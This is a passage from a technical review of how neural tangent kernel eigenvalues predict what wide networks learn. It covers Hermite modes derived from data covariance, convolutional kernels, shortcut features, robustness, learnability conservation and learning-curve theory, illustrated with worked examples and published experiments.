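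In the main test, a network of 256 units with erf activation learned from 20,000 inputs with 50 coordinates each. For the first 1,000 steps, its losses were indistinguishable from the linear model's, and the two models' outputs on individual test inputs also agreed. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network kept improving.

They also trained networks with four hidden layers to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. A fully connected network and a convolutional one both followed the linear model for about 1,000 steps, then started to learn the part of the labels that no linear function could fit. The theorem does not guarantee this agreement, because a few directions, such as overall brightness, contain much of the variance in natural images.

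### Hermite polynomials from the covariance

Uneven variance also gives the linear modes different eigenvalues, and it can move some quadratic modes ahead of linear ones. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) proposes a formula for the whole order that uses only the kernel and the data's covariance, which describes how each pair of input coordinates varies together.

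The covariance matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, the principal components, with variances $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ Let $z_i$ be an input's coordinate along component $i$, rescaled to variance 1. On inputs of typical length $r$, where $r^2=\sum_i\gamma_i$, the kernel is a power series in the inner product,

$$K(x,x')=\sum_\ell\frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}(x\cdot x')^\ell.$$

The proposed modes are products of Hermite polynomials, one for each principal component:

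$$\phi_\alpha(x)=\prod_i h_{\alpha_i}(z_i),\qquad \lambda_\alpha=c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the degree in component $i$ and $|\alpha|$ is the total degree. The first three Hermite polynomials are $h_0=1$, $h_1=z$ and $h_2=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. They arise because each mode must be perpendicular to those before it. If each term of the series is much smaller than the one before, the constant comes first and linear functions come next. The square $z^2$ is not perpendicular to the constant, but $z^2-1$ is.

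For example, for a two-layer ReLU network whose weights and biases all have variance 1, and inputs with a total variance of 1, the first three coefficients are $c_0=0.942$, $c_1=0.759$ and $c_2=0.306$. Suppose the two strongest components have variances 0.1 and 0.05, and a much weaker one, $z_w$, has variance 0.003.

| Function | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.94 |
| $z_1$ | 0.076 |
| $z_2$ | 0.038 |
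| $(z_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.0031 |
| $z_w$ | 0.0023 |
| $z_1z_2$ | 0.0015 |

A lazy network would learn the square of the strongest component before it learned a linear function of the weak one. That networks learn linear functions first is therefore only a rough rule for real images. The formula also implies that moving a linear task from a strong input direction to a weak one slows learning.

Karkada and colleagues proved the formula in limiting cases for normally distributed (Gaussian) data. For other data, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it. The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched those computed from kernel matrices on several image datasets. One of these tests used the ReLU tangent kernel on 32 × 32-pixel ImageNet images. They also identified three ways the formula can fail.

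The terms of the power series can shrink too slowly. For the ReLU tangent kernel, this happens when the initial biases are small compared with the weights. In the ImageNet test, the variance of the biases was three times that of the weights.

The inputs can also vary too much in length. For a kernel with a kink, such as ReLU's, the formula works only if many principal components share the variance, which keeps the lengths similar. Applying the effective-rank formula to the variances $\gamma_i$ instead of the kernel's eigenvalues gives an effective dimension, which measures how widely the variance is spread. An effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel, which also has a kink. CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, has an effective dimension of only about 9, although each image has 3,072 pixel values. For the ImageNet test, Karkada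 and colleagues partly evened out the variances and scaled every image to the same length, which raised the effective dimension to about 40. The close match for the ReLU kernel therefore applies to preprocessed images.

Finally, the data's distribution can be too far from normal for the predictions to be accurate. They were best on CIFAR-10, worse on photographs of house numbers, worse still on MNIST, and worst on a table of mushroom characteristics. The simpler datasets were harder to predict because their main components were further from a normal distribution.

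### Testing the Hermite order on trained networks

Karkada and colleagues also tested the order on networks that learn features. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units to fit one Hermite polynomial each, of either normally distributed data or CIFAR-5m images. They used fresh examples at every step and stopped training when the mean squared error reached 0.1.

The eigenvalues predicted the training times well, but the times grew as $\lambda^{-1/2}$ instead of the $\lambda^{-1}$ that a constant kernel implies. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn, not 100. Scaling the networks so that they trained lazily restored the $\lambda^{-1}$ growth, and pushing them further into feature learning gave about $\lambda^{-0.4}$. Varying the depth, width, learning rate, batch size and covariance did not notably change the $\lambda^{-1/2}$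 growth.

Feature learning therefore made the differences in learning speed smaller but preserved the order. The evidence covers only targets with a single polynomial. A network learning a mixture of polynomials could adapt its features to one of them and so change how fast it learns the others.

### Convolution favours nearby pixels

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters to every patch of an image. Take a network with one such layer and a separate output weight for each filter at each position. At infinite width, its kernel is an average over the $d$ positions,

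$$K_{\text{conv}}(x,x')=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d k\big(P_ix,\,P_ix'\big),$$

where $P_ix$ is the patch at position $i$ and $k$ is the kernel of a fully connected two-layer network on a single patch. Every mode with a positive eigenvalue is a sum of functions that each depend on one patch. The network can't learn the product of two pixels that never share a patch.

For example, suppose the input is a ring of 784 independent pixels, each 1 or −1, and the network has filters 25 pixels wide and ReLU activations without biases. The parity functions are still the eigenfunctions, but their eigenvalues now depend on how far apart their pixels are. Two pixels $s$ places apart share $25-s$ patches, and each is one of only 25 pixels in a patch instead of one of 784.

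| Function | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Product of neighbours | 0.0000016 | 0.000047 |
| Product of pixels 24 apart | 0.0000016 | 0.0000019 |
| Product of pixels 25 or more apart | 0.0000016 | 0 |

The convolutional network learns a product of neighbouring pixels about 30 times as fast as the fully connected one. It takes 27 times as long to learn the product as to learn a single pixel, while the fully connected network takes 820 times as long. The linear modes don't change, which helps explain why both networks trained on cats and horses followed the same linear model early in training. Hu and colleagues proved that a one-layer convolutional network of this kind, with erf activation and sufficiently large filters, has an infinite-width kernel close to that of a linear model.

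This kernel would be the same without weight sharing, if the network had different filters at every position. The output weights at different positions are independent and average to zero, so the terms that link one position to another vanish at infinite width.

Sharing matters once the network averages each filter's response over all positions, a step called global pooling. The kernel then compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other:

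$$K_{\text{pool}}(x,x')=\frac1{d^2}\sum_{i,j}k\big(P_ix,\,P_jx'\big).$$

With pooling, shifting an image around the strip leaves the kernel unchanged, so every mode with a positive eigenvalue gives the same value for an image and its shifted copies. The 784 products of neighbouring pixels are no longer separate modes. Only their sum is a mode, with the same eigenvalue each product had before. The only linear mode left is the total brightness. Pooling therefore helps when position is irrelevant to the task, but this network cannot learn a task in which position matters.

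Further convolutional layers combine patches into larger ones, so the network can represent functions at several scales. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) found that infinitely wide convolutional networks adapt to the spatial scale of a local target. This lets them avoid the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of examples needed grows rapidly with the input dimension, but only when the target is local.

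### Residual networks and transformers

Residual networks add a layer's input to its output through skip connections. In a fully connected residual network, these connections preserve the symmetry between input directions, provided that the inputs first pass through random weights with no preferred direction. For inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere, the infinite-width network's modes are therefore still spherical harmonics, but with different eigenvalues. The residual networks used for images are also convolutional, and researchers have mostly measured their kernels numerically. In the measurements already described, one mode dominated at initialisation, and ResNet18's top 50 modes captured relatively little of the CIFAR-10 labels.

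Symmetry only partly determines the eigenfunctions of transformers, the networks behind current language models. If a transformer has no information about word order, lets every word attend to every other, and averages its outputs over the text, then rearranging the words doesn't change the result. All its eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues must then be independent of word order. Position information and masks that hide later words remove this restriction.

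The vocabulary also has a symmetry. If every word starts with an independent random vector, swapping "cat" and "seven" in all the texts leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged. The kernel depends on which words match but carries no information about their meaning, so any early preference for grouping related words must come from how the text uses them or from earlier training. These symmetries don't determine all the modes or the size of their eigenvalues, so work on transformers relies on numerical methods such as Lanczos iteration.

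### Shortcuts as top modes

The result by Lim and colleagues that patterns tied to large clusters have large eigenvalues follows from a short calculation. Such patterns become shortcuts when they predict the training labels but fail elsewhere. The infinite-width kernel of a linear network is proportional to $x\cdot x'$, so each eigenfunction has the form $\phi(x)=x\cdot v$. Putting this into the eigenfunction equation gives

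$$\int (x\cdot s)(s\cdot v)\,p(s)\,ds=x\cdot\big(\mathbb E[ss^\top]\,v\big),$$

so $v$ must be an eigenvector of the matrix $\mathbb E[ss^\top]$.

Suppose cluster $k$ contains a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data and has centre $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. Then

$$\mathbb E[ss^\top]=\sum_k\pi_k\sigma_k^2\,I+\sum_k\pi_k\,\mu_k\mu_k^\top.$$

The first term adds the same amount to every eigenvalue. If the centres are perpendicular, the second adds $\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2$ to the eigenvalue in the direction of each centre $\mu_k$. In the earlier example, with cluster weights of 0.95 and 0.05, centres at distance 1 from the origin and a variance of 0.1, the eigenvalues in these two directions are 1.05 and 0.15, and all others are 0.1.

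The imbalance remains after training. Label the large cluster 1 and the small one −1. With the squared loss and unlimited data from this distribution, the network's weight along each centre has the size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sum_j\pi_j\sigma_j^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

which is $0.95/1.05=0.90$ for the large cluster and $0.05/0.15=0.33$ for the small one. The final output is $0.90\,x_1-0.33\,x_2$. An input that contains both patterns in full gets 0.57, so the majority pattern wins. If each cluster is normally distributed, the network misclassifies about 14% of the small cluster and 0.15% of the large one. With equally large clusters, the error would be 1.3% for both.

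This result requires variance within the clusters. If that variance were zero, both weights would be 1 and the imbalance would affect only the speed of learning. The formula describes the best linear function for the distribution, so it doesn't depend on lazy training.

A pattern that is learned more slowly can also end up with more influence. If the large cluster's centre moves to a distance of 0.2, its eigenvalue falls to 0.138, just below the small cluster's 0.15. But its final weight rises to 1.38, because a small input needs a large weight to reach the same target. Ranking the patterns by eigenvalue would then wrongly predict which one will dominate.

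Earlier work attributed shortcuts mainly to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing the outputs further from the decision boundary. Lim and colleagues proved for linear networks that the shortcut remains even with a strong penalty on large outputs. The penalty moves the boundary to the one that the squared loss produces, which still favours the larger cluster.

### How strong is the evidence from real images?

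The Waterbirds task is to distinguish waterbirds, mostly shown against water, from landbirds, mostly shown against land. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet correctly labelled 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the same kind of network recognised blond hair in 83% of blond women and 40% of blond men.

To relate these errors to the kernel, Lim and colleagues defined the availability of a set of labels $g$:

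$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^\top Kg}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It is a rescaled version of alignment. They compared the true labels with a "shortcut label", which was "waterbird on water" for Waterbirds, "blond woman" for CelebA and the colour of the digit for a coloured version of MNIST. The true task in coloured MNIST was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour agreed with the label in 95% of training images.

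They measured the empirical kernel on 500 training images during training. The table gives the shortcut label's availability minus the true label's after 1,000 updates, with the variation over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 |
| CelebA | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
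| Coloured MNIST | Two-layer ReLU | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 |

The average difference is positive in every case, but the Waterbirds and CelebA results are weak evidence. The researchers chose those shortcut labels after looking at the trained network's predictions. Even so, the predictions matched the shortcut labels only slightly more often than the true ones (about 83% versus 82% for Waterbirds and 95.3% versus 95.1% for CelebA).

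The constant mode could also account for the difference. About 22% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and the shortcut label switches 1.3% of the images' labels from 1 to −1, which brings the labels closer to a constant. A kernel with only a constant mode would give the shortcut label a lead of about 0.03, more than the measured 0.018. The CelebA label has the same problem, because it relabels blond men as not blond. Subtracting the mean from both sets of labels would remove this effect.

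Coloured MNIST provides better evidence because each colour and each class covers about half the images, so the constant mode can't explain a lead of 0.08 to 0.10. The network reached about 92% accuracy on test images in which colour was uninformative, compared with over 98% when trained on ordinary MNIST.

None of these measurements is a prediction from a kernel taken before training. Lim and colleagues also mapped which image regions affect each mode's contribution to a small convolutional network's output. Large-eigenvalue modes responded to the background in Waterbirds and to the background or the edges of the face in CelebA. The formula for these maps uses the initial kernel, but the researchers do not say when they measured the kernel they used.

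The starting weights strongly affected which feature the network relied on. On a dataset of cats and dogs in which colour was the shortcut, a ResNet-18 that started untrained relied on colour, and the shortcut label had the higher availability early and late in training. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animals themselves, and the true label had the higher availability throughout.

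Availability also failed to predict a shortcut. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, which first labelled everything a landbird. Its final predictions were closer to the background label than to the true label, even though the background label had lower availability throughout.

### Robust and fragile features

Modes with large eigenvalues also tend to be harder to disrupt with small changes to an image. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) split the prediction into modes, as described earlier, and treated each mode's contribution as a feature. A feature is useful if its sign predicts the label better than always guessing the more common class. It is robust if it still predicts some labels correctly after an adversary makes the most damaging change possible while altering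 each pixel by no more than a small amount.

On CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, the robust features overwhelmingly had the largest eigenvalues, so a wide network would learn them early. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful but fragile. The leading features looked similar for seven different kernel architectures. But using only the robust features did not produce a robust classifier.

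The Hermite formula may explain the link with eigenvalues. A linear mode divides the input's coordinate by its standard deviation, so a change of size $\epsilon$ along component $i$ changes the mode's value by $\epsilon/\sqrt{\gamma_i}$. In the earlier example, this is $3.2\epsilon$ for the component with variance 0.1 and $18\epsilon$ for the one with variance 0.003. The lower-variance component's mode has a small eigenvalue and is nearly six times as sensitive to changes in the input.

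Tsilivis and Kempe also found a network's vulnerabilities without training it or having access to its trained weights. They used the infinite-width kernel, the training data and the labels to calculate small input changes that would flip a prediction. These changes also fooled wide two-layer networks trained in the lazy regime.

A feature can be robust in this sense and still be a shortcut. A watery background covers much of a photograph and survives small changes to its pixels, but it is the wrong evidence for identifying a bird. A large eigenvalue can indicate that a pattern is easy to learn and hard to disturb, but not that it will still predict the label in new surroundings.

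## Does the spectrum predict what is learned from limited data?

A kernel's eigenvalues can be used to predict how quickly training removes the error along each mode, and how much of each mode the final function contains once the network fits every example. The second prediction also depends on the number of examples. Five training inputs give a kernel matrix with five eigenvectors, and training eventually fits them all. But the infinite-width kernel has infinitely many eigenfunctions, and five numbers can't determine the amount of each.

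The number of examples matters less early in training. Bowman and Montúfar (2022) proved in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* that a wide network at first learns each of the kernel's eigenfunctions at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, over the whole input space and not only at the training points. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with smooth activations. For the guarantee to hold up to training time $T$ at a given accuracy, the number of examples must grow roughly as $T^2$ and the width roughly as $T^4$, so a fixed dataset supports it only for a limited time.

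### The fit with the smallest norm

As explained earlier, a linearised network trained in small steps on the squared loss finds the smallest weight change that fits the data. The reason is that every step moves the weights along a sum of the training gradients. If the network starts with zero output everywhere, the final function is

$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,K^{-1}y.$$

To see what this means for the modes, write a function as $f=\sum_k a_k\phi_k$, with each eigenfunction scaled so that its average square is 1. The shortest weight change that produces $f$ has squared length

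$$\|f\|_K^2=\sum_k\frac{a_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

This is the squared kernel norm, and training ends at the fit that minimises it. For the two-layer ReLU network without biases on the circle, one unit of the constant function adds 1.6 to the squared norm, one unit of frequency 1 adds 2, and one unit of frequency 4 adds 58. Frequency 3 has eigenvalue zero, so no weight change can produce it.

At five evenly spaced training points, $\cos\theta$, $\cos4\theta$ and $\cos6\theta$ have identical values, so any mixture whose amounts add up to 1 fits targets with those values. The norm is smallest when the amounts are proportional to the eigenvalues, which gives about 95% $\cos\theta$, 3% $\cos4\theta$, 1% $\cos6\theta$ and a little of the higher frequencies. The network learns this mixture whichever wave produced the targets. The result is nearly right if that wave was $\cos\theta$, but if it was $\cos4\theta$,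 the mean squared error is 1.8 times that of a network that outputs zero everywhere.

A network that starts from a nonzero function ends at the fit closest to that function in kernel norm, according to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020). Real networks come close to the smallest-norm fit if they are wide enough. *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants* (2019) derives this from earlier convergence proofs, and *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) proves it for shallow ReLU networks.

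*A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) gives an easy way to make the starting output zero, which is to train two copies of a network from the same starting weights and use their difference divided by $\sqrt2$ as the output. At the start, the copies cancel and the kernel is the same as a single network's.

### A fixed supply of learnability

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated how well kernel regression learns each mode on average over random training sets. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived the same predictions more simply, using a quantity they call learnability.

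When regression fits the values of a single eigenfunction $\phi_k$ at $n$ training inputs, the learnability $\mathcal L_k$ is the amount of $\phi_k$ in the fitted function, averaged over training sets. It is 0 if regression recovers none of $\phi_k$ and 1 if it recovers all of it.

Simon and colleagues proved that the learnabilities of all the modes add up to the number of examples:

$$\sum_k\mathcal L_k=n.$$

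This conservation law holds exactly for every training set with an invertible kernel matrix. A ridge penalty, which adds $\delta$ times the squared kernel norm to the loss, reduces the total below $n$.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Put the values $\phi_k(x_i)$ in a table $\Phi$ with one row per mode, and the eigenvalues in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, so that $K=\Phi^\top\Lambda\Phi$. Regression multiplies the target's coefficients by $T=\Lambda\Phi K^{-1}\Phi^\top$. The diagonal entries of $T$ are the learnabilities for that training set, and their sum is the trace, which stays the same when the last factor moves to the front:

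$$\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda\Phi K^{-1}\Phi^\top)=\operatorname{tr}(\Phi^\top\Lambda\Phi K^{-1})=\operatorname{tr}(I)=n.$$

No kernel can therefore learn every function well from limited data. For example, the last-layer kernel of the 32-layer erf network described earlier has the same eigenvalue for all 64 odd-degree parities of seven inputs, and an eigenvalue of zero for every even-degree parity. With 32 examples, no two of them at opposite corners of the cube, each odd-degree parity has a learnability of exactly 0.5, so the network learns none of them well.

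Simon and colleagues used the law to show that full parity is hard for every fully connected network in the kernel limit. When the number of inputs $d$ is odd, the learnability of parity is the smallest of $2^{d-1}$ values that add up to at most $n$, so it can't exceed $n/2^{d-1}$. For 21 inputs and 100,000 examples, the learnability is below 0.1 and the mean squared error is at least 82% of the error from always outputting zero.

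### One threshold for all the modes

For a single training set, the share of a mode that regression recovers is exactly

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa_k},$$

where $1/\kappa_k$ is the squared norm of the cheapest function that imitates $\phi_k$ at the training points using only the other modes. Producing the mode itself costs $1/\lambda_k$. The smallest-norm fit mixes the real mode and the imitation, with more of whichever is cheaper.

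With many examples and many modes, removing one mode hardly changes the cost of imitation. Simon and colleagues therefore replace every $\kappa_k$ by a single number $\kappa$, and use the conservation law to find it:

$$\mathcal L_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa},\qquad \sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}=n.$$

The network learns modes with eigenvalues far above $\kappa$ almost completely and modes far below it hardly at all. More examples lower the threshold.

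### Five examples on the circle

For the circle, the calculation needs only the eigenvalues found earlier (0.608 for the constant, 0.5 for frequency 1, and so on). Every frequency above zero enters the sum twice, because sine and cosine count separately. With no ridge penalty, the learnabilities add up to 4.5 at $\kappa=0.1$ and 5.6 at $\kappa=0.05$. They add up to 5 when $\kappa$ is about 0.07.

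| Mode | Five random examples | Five evenly spaced examples | Twenty random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Frequency 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Frequency 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency 4 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Frequency 6 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The values for random examples come from the formula, while those for evenly spaced examples are exact. With five random examples, the modes in the table make up about 4.6 of the 5 units of learnability, and higher even frequencies make up the rest.

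The formula is exact only in the limit of large samples. With one training example, each mode's exact learnability is its eigenvalue divided by 2, the sum of all the eigenvalues. That gives 0.30 for the constant, 0.25 for frequency 1 and 0.08 for frequency 2, while the formula gives 0.28, 0.24 and 0.09.

The formula is less accurate for evenly spaced points than for random ones because its single threshold approximates them poorly. The exact $\kappa_k$ is 0.03 for frequency 1 and 0.51 for frequency 4, which frequency 1 can easily match exactly at those points. Random points are unevenly spaced, so they separate the low frequencies less cleanly and leave more learnability for the high ones.

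Adding biases to the network makes frequency 3 learnable and shows that modes compete. With five random examples, the learnability of frequency 3 rises from 0 to 0.15, but frequency 2 falls from 0.69 to 0.56 and frequency 4 from 0.20 to 0.12, although their eigenvalues stay the same. Frequency 1 also falls slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85, even though the biases raise its eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.7.

### From learnability to test error

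For a target with coefficients $a_k$ and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the predicted mean squared error on new examples, whose labels are equally noisy, is

$$E=\frac{n}{n-\sum_k\mathcal L_k^2}\left[\sum_k(1-\mathcal L_k)^2a_k^2+\sigma^2\right].$$

The bracket contains the part of each mode that regression misses, plus the noise. The factor in front accounts for the variation between training sets, which arises because regression fits the missed part and the noise using modes that it can learn. With five examples on the circle, this factor is 3.1. For targets with an average square of 1, the predicted error is 0.05 at frequency 1, 0.30 at frequency 2 and 2.0 at frequency 4. With no examples, regression would output zero and have an error of 1, so five examples are predicted to increase the error at frequency 4.

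Simon and colleagues found that, without a ridge penalty, the error initially rises with the number of examples for every mode whose eigenvalue is below $\sum_j\lambda_j^2/(2\sum_j\lambda_j)$. On the circle this threshold is 0.23, so the error rises at first even for frequency 2. Each further example adds one unit of learnability, which is split among the modes in proportion to $\mathcal L_k(1-\mathcal L_k)$, so half-learned modes gain the most.

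In high dimensions, the error falls in stages as the number of examples grows. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere with $d$ coordinates, there are about $d^k/k!$ modes of degree $k$. Bordelon and colleagues showed that a network in the kernel limit learns degree $k$ only when the number of examples roughly matches the number of those modes. By the conservation law, with 60,000 examples, each of the 307,719 quadratic modes in 784 dimensions can have a learnability of at most 0.19, whatever the network's depth or activation function.

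Some targets also suit a kernel better than others. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, measure this with the label energy defined earlier. If one target has a larger share of its energy in the top $K$ modes than another for every $K$, then without label noise its error, relative to its size, is lower for any number of examples. A larger share at only one value of $K$ doesn't guarantee a lower error.

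### When more training stops helping

Stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, which links the forecast about training time to the one about data. Simon and colleagues treat a ridge $\delta$ as equivalent to a training time of $n/\delta$ when the loss is averaged over the $n$ examples. Under the formula, $\kappa$ is then at least one over the training time. This lower limit determines which modes the network learns when training is short, and more examples make little difference. With long training, $\kappa$ settles at the value set by the number of examples, and training further has little effect.

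For five examples on the circle, the change comes at a time of about $1/0.07\approx14$. With unlimited data, a network would have learned a fraction $1-e^{-0.0171\times14}=0.21$ of the frequency 4 mode by then. The learnability of that mode with five examples is 0.20. Training longer still improves the fit at the five points but can't recover much more of the mode.

Simon and colleagues propose this as an explanation of the "deep bootstrap". Nakkiran and colleagues had observed that networks trained for the same number of steps often perform alike even when their training sets differ in size. Simon and colleagues reproduced the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In kernel ridge regression on MNIST, the error curves for different training-set sizes also overlapped at first, then separated near the predicted time.

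### How closely the predictions matched experiments

Bordelon and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 10,000 units on inputs from a sphere in 30 dimensions, using targets made of harmonics of a single degree. The errors of both the networks and kernel regression, averaged over 25 trials, followed the predicted curves. The predictions also held for a network of 8,000 units in 25 dimensions that learned to copy another network whose output mixes harmonics of many degrees. They also matched the errors of a three-layer network on 8,000 MNIST images.

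Simon and colleagues compared predicted and measured learnability in ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. The targets were eigenfunctions on the circle, the cube and the sphere, and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Predictions agreed well with measurements in every case, for both learnability and test error. On an eight-dimensional cube, the predictions remained informative down to a width of 50. Higher learning rates tended to make the match worse.

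Tests of kernel regression alone have used larger datasets. In *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) predicted the error of regression on MNIST with the tangent kernel of a five-layer ReLU network, for training sets of 2 to 20,000 images. The predictions agreed with the measured error averaged over 50 random training sets.

A network of fixed width eventually departs from the theory as the dataset grows. Canatar and colleagues found that the theory closely matched a two-layer network with 50,000 units learning a linear target in 25 dimensions, but not at large sample sizes. There, the finite number of weights and the random initialisation added error that the infinite-width kernel doesn't include.

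Simon and colleagues' derivation assumes that the eigenfunctions' values at random inputs behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. This is false on the circle, where the constant eigenfunction never varies and a single angle determines every sine and cosine. The formula still came within about 0.02 of the exact learnabilities in the one-example calculation. But it can fail. Simon and colleagues note that Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart found that the assumption doesn't quite hold for some noisy, low-dimensional data.

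Misiakiewicz and Saeed replaced this assumption with weaker conditions and proved explicit error bounds for finite samples. They require that the leading eigenfunctions rarely take extreme values and that the remaining modes together act almost like a fixed ridge penalty. Common kernels on high-dimensional spheres meet these conditions, although their eigenfunctions are not independent.

The image experiments also use information that a forecaster may lack. Misiakiewicz and Saeed estimated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from 25,000 images, more than the largest training set they tested. Predicting the error requires labels for such a sample, but computing the learnabilities requires only the kernel and enough unlabelled inputs to estimate its spectrum.

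### Why a good average can hide an unlearned mode

The error formula weights each mode's missing part by the square of its coefficient in the target, so a mode with a small coefficient can be absent from the network without affecting the total much. Suppose 99% of a target's squared size lies in frequency 1 and 1% in frequency 3, and the network has no biases. As the number of examples grows, the error falls towards 1% of the target's squared size, which looks like success even though the learnability of frequency 3 is still exactly zero.

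Classification accuracy can hide even more. In the earlier majority-vote example, the network got every sign right but missed a quarter of the target's squared size. A pattern that decides the label on only 1% of inputs is also easy to miss, because it can change overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

A dataset can also have too few examples for a network to learn a mode that it could learn in principle. When Bordelon and colleagues trained four-layer networks with 500 units per layer, the networks began to learn targets of degree 2 only with more than 200 examples, and never began to learn the degree-4 target at any training-set size tested. If a small degree-4 part were mixed into a mostly linear target, the overall error would still fall steadily as the network learned the linear part.

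Canatar and colleagues showed that the part of a target in zero-eigenvalue modes, which the network cannot learn, acts like label noise and disturbs the modes it does learn, even when the labels are accurate. More examples average out this disturbance but never recover the missing part. To measure how much of a particular mode is in the learned function, one can multiply the trained network's outputs on fresh inputs by $\phi_k$ and average the products, which requires no labels.

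## Do finite networks learn in the predicted order?

In most experiments so far, modes with smaller eigenvalues have been harder for finite networks to learn, as the kernel predicts. The kernel has been much worse at predicting how accurate the networks become. Proofs guarantee the order only for very wide networks.

### What the theorems guarantee

Early proofs that wide networks follow their kernels needed a width that grows with the number of examples and with one over the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Cao, Fang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, showed in 2021 that a narrower network is enough if only the leading modes matter. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent on the squared loss, with inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1. Take all the modes with eigenvalues of at least $\lambda$. Let $c_y$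 be the labels' projections on those modes and $c_T$ the remaining error's projections after $T$ steps. Then, with a suitable step size,

$$\|c_T\|\le 2(1-\lambda)^T\,\|c_y\|+\varepsilon.$$

The theorem holds with high probability under two main conditions.

- The number of examples is at least of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the larger of $1/g^2$ and $M^4r^2$. Here $g$ is the gap between $\lambda$ and the next smaller eigenvalue, $r$ is the number of modes in the group, and $M$ is the largest value that any of their eigenfunctions takes.
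- The width is at least a polynomial in $T$, $1/\lambda$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

The width condition depends on the smallest eigenvalue in the group, not in the whole kernel matrix. A network too narrow to fit its training set can therefore still learn the leading modes at the predicted rate, whatever the labels are. Cao and colleagues also trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 examples of targets that mixed spherical harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The results agreed with the theory, which also held for some inputs that were not evenly spread.

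That theorem covers errors at the training points. The one by Bowman and Montúfar, introduced earlier, covers the whole input distribution but assumes that the initial output is zero. It compares the finite network with an ideal one that has infinite width and unlimited data. If $\Delta_k(t)$ is the difference between their residuals along the top $k$ modes, then for all times $t$ up to $T$,

$$\|\Delta_k(t)\|^2\le\left(\frac{1-e^{-\lambda_kt}}{\lambda_k}\right)^2\varepsilon,$$

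provided that the width is at least of order $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ and the number of examples at least of order $T^2/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.

The factor in brackets explains why leading modes follow the forecast more closely. A finite network's kernel differs slightly from the one used in the forecast, so the residual keeps deviating from its predicted path. Training removes these deviations quickly along fast modes, but they accumulate throughout training along slow ones. At time 100, the squared factor is 1 for an eigenvalue of 1 and about 4,000 for an eigenvalue of 0.01.

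Learning the top $k$ modes takes about $1/\lambda_k$ time. To guarantee a squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ by then, the theorem requires a width of order $\lambda_k^{-8}/\varepsilon^2$ and $\lambda_k^{-6}/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Dividing $\lambda_k$ by ten multiplies the required width by 100 million and the number of examples by a million. Bowman and Montúfar report that the width required by Cao and colleagues grows even faster, at least as fast as $\lambda_k^{-14}$.

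For an eigenvalue of 0.01 and a squared error of 0.1, the first formula gives a width of about $10^{18}$, ignoring constants. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about networks of practical size, although such networks may still learn in the predicted order. The required width is less sensitive to the size of the dataset. For a fixed training time, it only needs to grow in proportion to the number of examples, while typical earlier proofs required a higher power of that number.

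### How finite samples and widths disturb the waves

On the circle the exact modes are known, so one can measure the disturbance directly. Kalvankar showed that with $n$ random training points, the eigenvalue for frequency $k$ becomes, on average,

$$\lambda_k^{(n)}=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\lambda_k+\frac{K(0)}{n},$$

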